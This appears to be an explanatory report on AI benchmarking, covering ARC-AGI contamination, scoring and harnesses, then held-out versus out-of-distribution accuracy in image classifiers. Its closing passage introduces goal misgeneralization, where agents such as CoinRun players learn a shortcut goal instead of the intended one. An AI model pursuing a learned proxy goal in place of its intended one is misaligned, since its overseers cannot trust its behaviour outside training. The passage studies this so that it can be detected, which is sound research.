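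ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. The best program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks, and the best in 2024 solved 53.5%. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a preview of OpenAI's o3 model then solved 76% of the semi-private tasks at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% at $20,000 per task. In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1.

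### Secret tasks of a familiar kind

Keeping the test tasks private stops developers from training on them, but does not make them out-of-distribution. If the designers draw the private tasks from the same distribution as the public ones, the private set is a held-out test, and a model can pass it by weak generalisation.

This mattered little while developers had only a few hundred tasks to train on. But a company can now have a model write and solve new tasks, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) estimates that this process can produce millions of tasks. Suppose one kind of rule makes up one in 100,000 tasks. A set of 400 public tasks has a 99.6% chance of containing no example of it, while a million tasks generated from the same distribution have about a one in 22,000 chance. A model trained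 on all of them will have practised nearly every kind of rule in the private set.

The Foundation believes that this has happened to both grid tests, whether or not any company intended it. Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the grids as numbers with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. The model's reasoning still included "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC-AGI's colour code. That pairing of numbers and colours is arbitrary, so the model had almost certainly learned it from ARC-AGI material.

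But the colour code is public, and the Foundation released the public tasks for people to learn from. The remark therefore does not show that Google trained on private or generated tasks, or that knowing the code improved the score. A tester could learn more by replacing the numbers with unfamiliar symbols and comparing scores on the same tasks, though even a large drop would show only that the model depended on the usual format.

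### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The player is not told the rules or the goal. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

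To check that two games were different enough, the designers compared programs that solve them. Let L₁ and L₂ be the lengths of two programs that each solve one game, and L₁₂ the length of a single program that solves both. The designers considered the games too similar if

L₁₂ ≤ ½(L₁ + L₂).

The reasoning is that a programmer has to write a shared rule only once. But the threshold is lenient. If each separate program has 200 lines, the games fail the check only if 200 lines are enough for both, which means a solver for one is nearly a solver for the other. Two games with a 240-line joint program would pass, although their solutions share 160 lines. The result also depends on how well the programmer shortens the code.

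Other checks guarded against winning by luck. A program that pressed random keys for a million moves had to fail every level after the first. The designers also mapped the positions a player could reach and estimated how often random play would win, with a limit of one in 10,000. They made exceptions for first levels, and in one public game random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

A player with little understanding can still win by searching more cleverly. The winner of a 2025 preview competition used a network that predicted which moves would change the screen, and scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The Foundation says both top entries explored as many moves as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination.

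### Scoring by the number of moves

ARC-AGI-3 discourages such searching by counting moves. If people typically complete a level in h moves and a model takes a moves, the model scores (h/a)² on that level, up to a cap slightly above 100%. A model that needs twice as many moves as people gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels have more weight, and failed levels score zero. To save money, the Foundation stops a model that has used 5h moves on a level.

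Squaring the ratio gives models lower scores than a simple ratio would. The Foundation defends squaring by arguing that a simple ratio would still give 50% to a model that needs twice as many moves as people, and so would not separate nearly human play from much clumsier play.

The squaring cannot explain the lowest scores. A model that completes a level on the last permitted move scores (1/5)², or 4%, on that level. The best model at launch scored 0.5% in total, so it completed levels carrying at most an eighth of the total weight. The limit on moves may have lowered scores more, because players must complete the levels in order. A model that needs six times the human number of moves on level 2 never reaches level 3, even if it would have played level 3 well.

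Higher scores are ambiguous. A model can score 64% by finishing every level with 25% more moves than people, since 1/1.25² = 0.64, or by matching people on levels carrying 64% of the weight and failing the rest. Reporting completion and efficiency separately would be clearer, though the Foundation does publish replays, so readers can check which happened.

### The human baseline

The launch's headline claim that humans score 100% does not mean that a typical person does, because the Foundation accepted a game only if at least two people finished it. It tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games, with about ten people per game. If each person had only a 20% chance of finishing a game, the game would still pass 62% of the time.

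The figures for the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 342 attempts, and testers completed the game in 145 of them (42%). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% under the official scoring.

The core claim in ARC Prize's account of the human tests is that people can solve every game without training, which is narrower than the headline. Requiring two successful players per game is enough to support that claim, and it excludes impossible items like those in Apple's River Crossing test. But no individual has matched the "100%" for humans. Testers completed an average of about nine games per session, while a model that scores 100% has completed all of them by itself.

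The value of h was originally the second-best player's number of moves on each level. The Foundation changed it to the median after finding a level where an unlucky early choice made the lowest number of moves impossible to achieve. The median includes only people who completed the level, so on hard levels it reflects the better players. The change, along with a higher cap on level scores, raised scores by only about half a point.

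Counting moves also favours models in one respect, because a model can write thousands of words of reasoning before a move without lowering its score. Human testers had little reason to think for long before acting, since they earned $5 for each game they finished and nothing extra for finishing it in few moves. A model that needs fewer moves than people has learned from less interaction with the game, but not necessarily with less time or computation.

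### A private set that differs from the public one

The Foundation uses 25 of the games as a public demonstration and keeps 55 semi-private and 55 private. It gave the hidden games a wider range of rules and little overlap with the public games, so practising on the public games or imitations of them should help less than it did with the grids.

According to the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the hidden games are also significantly harder for both people and AI. A lower score on the hidden games than on the public ones can therefore be due to unfamiliar rules or greater difficulty. ARC Prize's testing policy, however, describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper's account better than the policy's.

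Human scores on both sets would help separate the causes. Suppose a model drops from 80% to 50% and people drop from 60% to 45%. Difficulty would then account for roughly half of the model's drop. The Foundation has released human data only for the public games.

The Foundation also watches this gap for signs of a leak, since a narrowing gap may mean that companies have trained on the semi-private games. This check stops working as scores on both sets approach 100%, because the gap then shrinks whether or not anything leaked.

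### From under 1% to 100%

A *harness* is the software that runs a model during a test and controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. The Foundation's official harness at launch was deliberately simple. It gave the model a prompt saying that it was playing a game and should win, carried each reply into the next turn and provided no tools. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%.

The Foundation wanted to exclude harnesses that contain people's knowledge of the games. It demonstrated the problem with a program that completes all 25 public games by replaying human moves. A subtler example is a Duke University harness developed on three public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another public game, but on a different game the model scored 0% with and without the harness.

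In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the official harness handicapped its models. The harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with *compaction*, in which the model summarises a long history before continuing. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

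OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result, but the comparison is sound because the model and the games were the same both times. The settings contain no information about the games, and OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the Foundation's reply that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

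Since September, the Foundation has reported results with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own features for preserving reasoning and compacting long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The adapter also cut the cost of the test from about $26,000 to $19,000.

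The table shows scores on the semi-private games. The middle column combines scores from the official harness used until July and the Standard harness, because both are plain and do not depend on the provider.

| Model | Date (2026) | Official or Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
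| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The score for Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the Standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. It is probably an adapter score, because the figures in *Results* for the other two models match their adapter scores.

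Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the Standard harness and trails it by 2 points with adapters. The 11-point lead could be due to chance, because the Foundation runs each test only once. If a model's scores on individual games have a standard deviation of 40 points, its average over 55 games has a standard error of 5.4 points. Chance can't plausibly explain a 37-point gap between two harnesses for the same model.

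Which harness to use depends on the claim being tested. The Standard score is evidence of how well a model copes when it has to write down everything it will need. The adapter score is better evidence of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, because that task does not involve forgetting its own reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's results support this reading. More reasoning effort raised its score from 38.6% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, while with the adapter it scored at least 98.4% at every one of those effort levels.

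### The December competition results

Entries to the Foundation's competitions must run without internet access on limited hardware, which excludes commercial models and protects the private tasks much better than a company's promise does. On 4 December 2026 the Foundation announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, as Faisal reports. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, as EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%.

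*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading systems, which uses a compressed open model. In ARC-AGI-3, the model plays short series of moves to test its guesses about a game, and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code in files. It learns each game through these files and its context, without changing its weights. The system scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3.

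Those two scores come from leaderboards that teams could see while competing, so they are open to Hardt's objection that teams adapt to visible scores. Teams made 98,208 submissions across the two competitions. The final private scores of 91.25% and 72.56% are better evidence, but they still measure systems that people designed for these tests, so the developers did some of the generalising.

### What a near-perfect score shows

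GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% is fairly strong evidence that it generalises to new games. The model had no instructions, and the Foundation had kept the games secret and designed them to differ from the public ones. The model used fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of the levels, which rules out a blind search. ARC Prize also observed it writing a game's mechanics as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and using them to plan. That is close to the intended solution, though a model's written reasoning may not fully reflect how it chooses its moves.

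The main doubt is whether a model has trained on similar games. The format and 25 sample games have been public since March, so a company could have generated thousands more and trained on them, as the Foundation believes happened with the grids. The Foundation tries to discount scores that come from such targeting, but it cannot inspect a company's training data. It can establish that the hidden games differ from its public games, but not from everything a model has trained on.

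The rise from under 1% to 99.9% in less than six months doesn't settle whether the test entered the training data, because the official harness lowered the earlier scores. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 38.3% on the public games in July.

A model trained on thousands of generated games would still have to discover the rules of each new one, which takes more than recalling answers. But its success would show generalisation within a family of games, which is closer to the local end of Chollet's scale than the broad end. Progress elsewhere makes it less likely that such a model's skill is purely narrow. Faisal notes that the organisers see the same abilities in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

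Better evidence would come from games written by an unconnected team, in a different visual format, after the model's training had ended. The Foundation is instead planning ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Because this changes the ability being tested as well as the items, poor results would not show whether practice inflated the scores on ARC-AGI-3. Models may do badly because inventing ideas is harder than learning games.

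### Other ways to protect a test

Making a new version of a test every year is expensive, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from near zero to near perfect in less than six months. Testers have several cheaper defences, which protect against different problems.

| Defence | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Items written after training ended | Training on those items | Practice on older items of the same kind |
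| New items from a generator for every test | Recall of particular answers | Practice on the generator's whole range |
| Terms that forbid companies to keep test data | Training on items sent for testing | Breaches that outsiders cannot detect |
| Offline tests | Leaks during the test | Training on similar items beforehand |

Dated items protect a test only against models that finished training before the items' dates, so the test needs a continuing supply of new items. A program can generate them, but this makes the distribution easier to learn, especially if the generator is public. A developer can then produce unlimited training items, and fresh test items measure only weak generalisation.

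Testers can combine randomisation with material released after the model's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI points to a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game that came out after the model's cutoff. The model cannot have memorised that challenge. But the game is a sequel, so the model may have known many of the rules from the first game, and one success is a small sample.

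Data-retention terms can conflict with a company's own safety rules. The Foundation requires companies to keep none of the test data. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in June 2026 the Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic's retention requirement would have exposed the hidden tasks. This kept the tasks hidden but left the public without an official score for a leading new model. By late July, the Foundation was putting Anthropic's "Fable-class" models at around 20% on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

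## Reading out-of-distribution scores beside held-out scores

A model's held-out score often predicts its out-of-distribution score. This is the best argument for relying on held-out tests. If the model with the higher held-out score nearly always does better on shifted data too, engineers can choose between models without collecting shifted data.

### Repeating the collection of ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to make a second ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure. They searched the same photo site, Flickr, for pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Paid workers saw grids of 48 candidates for a class and selected the ones that belonged to it. The researchers chose 10,000 images so that the *selection frequency*, the share of workers who selected an image, matched that of the original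 set in each class. It averaged 0.73 in the new set, ImageNetV2, and 0.71 in the original.

Scores fell by about 10 to 14 points on the new test set. If it had replicated the original test set perfectly, it would have been a fresh held-out test, and the scores would have stayed the same.

| Model | Original accuracy | ImageNetV2 accuracy | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |
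| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 → 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 → 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |
| Fisher vectors (not a neural network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 → 65 |

The models' ranking hardly changed. A straight line with a slope of 1.11 fitted the results well, so a model that scored 10 points higher than another on the old images scored about 11 points higher on the new ones.

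Chance cannot explain the drop, since the margin of error for 10,000 images is about one point. Another possible cause was the danger Hardt described, that researchers adapt their models to a test set they can see. If that had caused the drop, later models should have improved less on the new images than on the old ones, but they improved slightly more. Recht and colleagues admit that adaptation could still have inflated every model's score by the same amount.

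They think small differences in the human selection step caused most of the drop. They made two further test sets from the same correctly labelled candidates, and the choice of images made a large difference. Average accuracy was 3.2 points below that on the original test set when the workers' selection frequency averaged 0.85, and 2.1 points above it when the frequency averaged 0.93. Matching the frequencies may not have matched the difficulty. As few as ten workers judged each candidate, so some unclear pictures will have got a high frequency by chance.

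A drop of 11 points can therefore occur without any shift that a designer intended, and the ranking of models can survive it.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how far this regularity extends, using more than 3,000 trained models. For each shift, they plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its held-out accuracy. On many plots, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. Changing the network's design, the amount of training data or the length of training moved a model along the line but rarely off it.

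The line is straightest when both axes use the *probit* scale. This scale replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability a. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale stretches the ends of the range, where a gain of one percentage point is harder to achieve.

In the ImageNetV2 table, fitting the line on the probit scale gives a closer prediction for Fisher vectors. An ordinary straight line through PNASNet and AlexNet predicts 21.1%, which is 3 points too low. A line through the same two models on the probit scale predicts 25.3%, which is about 1 point too high.

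Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose the images in a test set have difficulties τ that follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A model with skill s classifies an image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). Averaging over the images gives an accuracy of

Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

On the probit scale, accuracy is then a linear function of skill for every test set, so models' accuracies on any two test sets fall on a line when plotted against each other. The crucial assumption is that a single number describes a model's skill on all images. A model that relies on a shortcut violates this assumption, because it can do very well on images where the cue holds and poorly on images where it fails.

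The table gives R² for several of the plots, where 1 means that held-out accuracy predicts OOD accuracy perfectly.

| Shift | R² |
|---|---|
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) to a repeat of its collection | 0.997 |
| Satellite images to later years | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs to new cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| The same, networks trained from scratch | 0.536 |
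| CIFAR-10 to images with random noise | 0.44 |

The Camelyon17 tissue images were a clear exception. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital, and the spread remained large after averaging ten training runs of each model. Miller and colleagues found a partial explanation for the noisy images, where R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the photographs.

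Even a high R² also leaves comparisons between similar models uncertain. Suppose the models' OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, R² is 0.99, and the slope is 1. The typical deviation from the line is then 1 point. If two models differ by 5 points on held-out data, the one with the higher held-out score will almost certainly score higher OOD too. If they differ by 1 point, this will happen only about 76% of the time. Held-out scores reliably separate AlexNet from PNASNet, but engineers usually choose between models that are much closer.

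### Effective robustness

The line also provides a standard for judging an OOD score. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced *effective robustness*, which is a model's OOD accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its held-out score. Testers fit the line to the scores of many ordinary models.

The prediction is easiest to work out on the closely related *logit* scale, which uses the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Suppose that, according to the fitted line, the shift halves these odds. A model with 75% held-out accuracy has odds of 3 to 1. Halving them gives 1.5 to 1, so the predicted out-of-distribution accuracy is 60%.

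| Model | Held-out | Predicted OOD | Measured OOD | Raw gap | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 60% | 66% | 9 points | +6 points |
| B | 90% | 82% | 82% | 8 points | 0 |
| C | 50% | 33% | 33% | 17 points | 0 |

Model A scores 6 points above its predicted accuracy, although it still loses 9 points to the shift. Model B loses fewer points than A but has no effective robustness. Its drop is smaller because halving the odds lowers a high accuracy by fewer points. Similarly, on ImageNetV2, the more accurate PNASNet lost 10.7 points and VGG-19 lost 12.3, although both are close to the line.

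B scores 16 points higher on the new data, so A's greater effective robustness is no reason to prefer A there. Effective robustness helps to explain where a gain came from, which is why Koh and colleagues ask developers to report both scores for WILDS. If a new training method raises the OOD score only as much as the line predicts, it has produced a better model in general but hasn't reduced the effect of the shift.

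The 2020 study tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings and found that they rarely scored higher on out-of-distribution tests than their held-out scores predicted. Training on more varied data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts. Robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise, was at most weakly related to robustness to natural ones.

An effective robustness of zero means only that a model is as robust as the models used to fit the line. If all of them rely on the same shortcut, a new model that relies on it just as much will score zero.

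### Models with different training data

Effective robustness requires a held-out score, which is hard to define when models have different training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a CLIP model without close matches to the test sketches. When they predicted its score on the sketches from its ImageNet accuracy, its effective robustness was about 31 points. But the model had trained on web images, so ImageNet was not a held-out test for it.

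Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of held-out reference set can change which models appear more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, and used ImageNetV2 as the OOD test. The YFCC models mostly appeared more robust when the reference was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models mostly did when it was held-out YFCC images. A model tends to score low on a reference that doesn't match its training data, which lowers its predicted OOD accuracy and makes its actual OOD accuracy look high by comparison.

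They propose using both references at once. For two references with accuracies x and y, the predicted OOD accuracy p satisfies

logit(p) = w₁ logit(x) + w₂ logit(y) + b,

and the tester estimates w₁, w₂ and b from models trained on either dataset or a mixture of the two. In a comparison of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, this reduced the average effective robustness of the ImageNet networks from 3.9 points to 0.6 on one test. The apparent advantage of CLIP models also shrank.

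The method requires held-out images from each training set, so outsiders cannot apply it to a commercial model with secret training data. They can still compare out-of-distribution scores, but they cannot tell how much of any difference is due to robustness.

### Lines that slope downwards

Held-out accuracy is misleading if models with higher held-out scores tend to score lower on shifted data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports this pattern in Camelyon17 and four of five other datasets.

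For Camelyon17, the researchers took ten networks trained with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the training data. This gave 1,000 classifiers. For almost every network, the classifiers with higher held-out accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital. The differences in held-out accuracy were small, so the researchers also trained classifiers with a method that pushes them to rely on different features. These classifiers covered a much wider range of held-out accuracy, and the plot of accuracy at the new hospital against held-out accuracy had an obvious downward slope, though part of it also sloped upwards.

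Earlier studies could easily miss this. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers with ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot, the points formed a vertical line. They list five patterns that a tester might see:

| Pattern on the plot | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Rising line | A mild shift, where held-out gains carry over |
| Vertical line | Underspecification, where equal held-out scores hide different rules |
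| Low horizontal line | A shift too severe for any of the models |
| No clear trend | Underspecification in a task that is also hard to learn |
| Falling line | Held-out gains that come from features that mislead on the new data |

The classifiers trained to differ show that the trade-off exists in Camelyon17, but not how often engineers would encounter it with ordinary models. The other datasets are better evidence of that, because the researchers used standard training methods there. Teney and colleagues don't claim to know how common the trade-off is, but they sensibly advise against keeping only the version of a network with the best held-out score. An engineer who does so may throw away the version that works best elsewhere, and will then never see the trade-off.

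### When a benchmark cannot reveal a shortcut

A *spurious correlation* is a link between a cue and the label that holds in the training data but not in general, such as the link between grass and the label "cow". If models exploit such links, those with better held-out scores should have worse OOD scores, but most benchmarks don't show this pattern. One explanation is that harmful spurious correlations are rare. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the benchmarks are at fault instead. They call a benchmark *misspecified* if its shift doesn't make the spurious correlations harmful. They audited leading datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line.

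Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the concern with a network that learned to recognise a collapsed lung. Many of the X-rays showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A network that relies on the tube will do well at any hospital whose images also show treated patients, but it will miss untreated patients.

An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that in a good benchmark, any feature that predicts the label in training without causing it must have a reversed or sufficiently weaker correlation with the label in the test data.

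To see what "sufficiently" means, suppose three models differ only in how often they use the shortcut. Each is right 80% of the time when it uses the intended rule, and the shortcut is right on 95% of held-out items.

| Share of items on which the model uses the shortcut | Held-out | Shifted: shortcut right on 90% | Shifted: right on 80% | Shifted: right on 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
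| 40% | 86% | 84% | 80% | 68% |
| 80% | 92% | 88% | 80% | 56% |

When the shortcut's accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, the model that uses it most is still the best on the shifted data. The line slopes downwards only when the shortcut becomes less accurate than the model is when it uses the intended rule, which is 80% here. So a test can weaken a spurious correlation and still give higher scores to models that use it more.

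The coloured digits in DomainBed meet the condition. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) calls them an anomaly in that collection because the link between colour and label flips in the test data, so higher validation accuracy goes with lower test accuracy. The satellite images in WILDS probably don't meet it. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that the WILDS test images come from later years and don't reverse the correlations in the training data.

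However, a rising line doesn't prove that a benchmark is misspecified. Suppose three other models all use the shortcut on 40% of items, but are 70%, 80% and 90% accurate when they use the intended rule. Their held-out scores are again 80%, 86% and 92%. When the shortcut is right on only 50% of the shifted items, they score 62%, 68% and 74%. The points form a perfect rising line because the models all use the shortcut equally often, even though the shift lowers every model's score by 18 points.

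To separate the two explanations, a tester can add models whose reliance on the suspected cue is known to differ. If these models still lie on the rising line, the benchmark probably cannot detect that shortcut. Zech and colleagues did something similar with their five pneumonia networks and found the expected reversal, with out-of-distribution scores falling as held-out scores rose.

The lack of a linear relation between held-out and out-of-distribution accuracy is also only weak evidence that a benchmark is good, since random noise broke this relation for CIFAR-10 without reversing any cue's link with the label. Stanford HAI reports that the researchers advise prioritising benchmarks without this relation, which is known as accuracy on the line. That is a reasonable first filter, but the designer still has to name the cue and check that its link with the label has changed.

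Whether a test is "misspecified" also depends on its purpose. If a company wants to know how well its network will read satellite images next year, a test on later images is appropriate whether or not it exposes a shortcut. A correlation can hold for most people in the new data and fail badly for the rest, which is a problem for the more radical reply that correlations which hold in aggregate on that data are not spurious at all.

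### Averages that hide failing groups

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for these failures in benchmarks where OOD accuracy rises with held-out accuracy. Their method, OODSelect, searches the OOD test set for a subset of a given size on which models with higher held-out accuracy do worst relative to the others. They used one group of models to choose the subset and another to measure the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the subset, so the result doesn't depend on quirks of the first group.

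In one experiment, researchers trained 1,800 networks on four collections of chest X-rays to detect abnormalities, and tested them on a fifth collection. Across all 71,433 test images, the correlation between held-out and out-of-distribution accuracy was +0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images, it was −0.60. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The other benchmarks had smaller subsets with a clear negative correlation, ranging from about 6% of the images in a collection of drawings and photographs to half of a set of online comments.

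MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* says that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second. That is true of average accuracy over those patients, but not necessarily of each patient. If better networks do much worse on a minority of the images, and all the networks do about equally well on the rest, the correlation over the whole subset could be negative.

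Some of those images may have wrong labels, since a better network is more often marked wrong on a mislabelled image. The researchers checked the images that networks most often got wrong and found a correlation near zero, which they take as evidence that their subsets are not just difficult or noisy. But almost all networks fail on such images, so their results vary too little to show much correlation, and the check only partly answers the objection.

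It is also hard to say what the subsets have in common. In the X-rays, conditions of the lung lining were somewhat more common in the subset than in the full test set (68% against 61%). The subsets also depend on the models. General-purpose models that match images with text, used without further training, had correlations between 0.62 and 1.00 on the selected images. OODSelect is therefore good evidence that a rising line can hide systematic failures, but it can't show how common those failures are, because its search chooses subsets for their bad results.

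Groups that the tester defines in advance are easier to interpret. The Waterbirds dataset contains pictures of water birds and land birds, most on matching backgrounds. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports that standard training, which gives high average accuracy on such data, gave 57.3% accuracy in the worst group. Kumar found many of the affected training images by checking which predictions flipped after a fixed change to the input. Giving those images more weight raised worst-group accuracy to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the groups were known.

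Scores on small groups can be misleadingly high or low. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) chose settings by average accuracy over the groups in its validation data. In most datasets, the minority groups in that data had only two examples. The validation scores were considerably higher than the test scores and sometimes led to the wrong choice of settings. A model that guesses between two labels has a one in four chance of getting both examples right, so among 20 such models, at least one will almost certainly score 100% on that group.

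Reporting the worst of many groups has the opposite bias. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of 20 groups, and the test has 100 items per group. The lowest of the 20 scores will be around 84% by chance alone. A tester should therefore choose the groups before seeing the results, report the number of items and a margin of error for each, and confirm the worst result on fresh items.

Methods that estimate OOD accuracy without labels are no substitute for testing on labelled OOD data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail when the groups involve a strong spurious correlation, although they worked much better on groups without one.

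### Thousands of items, few shifts

Yu and colleagues note that most OOD benchmarks simply report average performance over the test environments. The usual margin of error for an average reflects only the choice of items, and only if they are independent, so an average over thousands of items can look more precise than it is.

The Camelyon17 test has 85,054 squares of tissue from ten slides. Squares from one slide share its staining, so a network that misreads one is more likely to misread the next. If results within a slide have a correlation ρ and each slide supplies m of the n squares, the effective number of independent squares is

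n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of ρ = 0.05 between related items, the effective sample size is only about 200, and the 95% margin for an accuracy of 70% grows from 0.3 to about 6 percentage points. Related items may also explain part of the wide spread on the Camelyon17 plot. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, Miller and colleagues found that filling the test set with altered copies of a few images made OOD accuracy vary more between models.

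For a claim about new shifts in general, each shift counts as one observation, just as each hospital does for a claim about new hospitals. Suppose a tester compares two models on four shifts with 10,000 items each, and the first model's lead is 4, 1, −1 and 2 points, an average of 1.5. If exactly one model is correct on 10% of the items, pooling all 40,000 gives a 95% interval from 1.2 to 1.8 points for the average lead on these four shifts. The four leads have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and treating them as four observations gives an interval from −1.8 to 4.8. If the four shifts are a fair sample, this wider interval estimates the average lead over similar shifts, and because it includes zero, it doesn't establish which model is better.

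A full report therefore has to vary more than the items.

| Source of uncertainty | How to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Choice of items | Resample the items, or whole slides or patients if the items are related |
| Training | Train several copies with different seeds |
| Prediction from the line | Refit the line to resampled sets of ordinary models |
| Choice of shifts | Treat each shift as one observation, and list the results separately |

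People reporting effective robustness can easily forget that the line is uncertain. In Shi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, predictions from a single reference were wrong by 1.1 to 2.4 points on average, so a gain of 1 point over the line means little. A gain of 6 points on one shift is much harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show how the model would do on other shifts. With the spread in the four-shift example, a tester would need about 20 shifts to narrow the margin to 1 point, however many images each shift contained.

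## Testing whether trained goals and safe behaviour hold in new situations

Engineers also train systems to pursue a goal or to behave safely. A system may instead learn a shortcut, which here means a different goal that earned the same reward in training. To find out whether it learned the intended goal or the shortcut, a tester needs a situation in which the two lead to different actions.

### The coin at the end of the level

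In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent acts in an environment, and a training algorithm makes the actions that led to reward more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent that aimed for the end earned the same reward as one that aimed for the coin.

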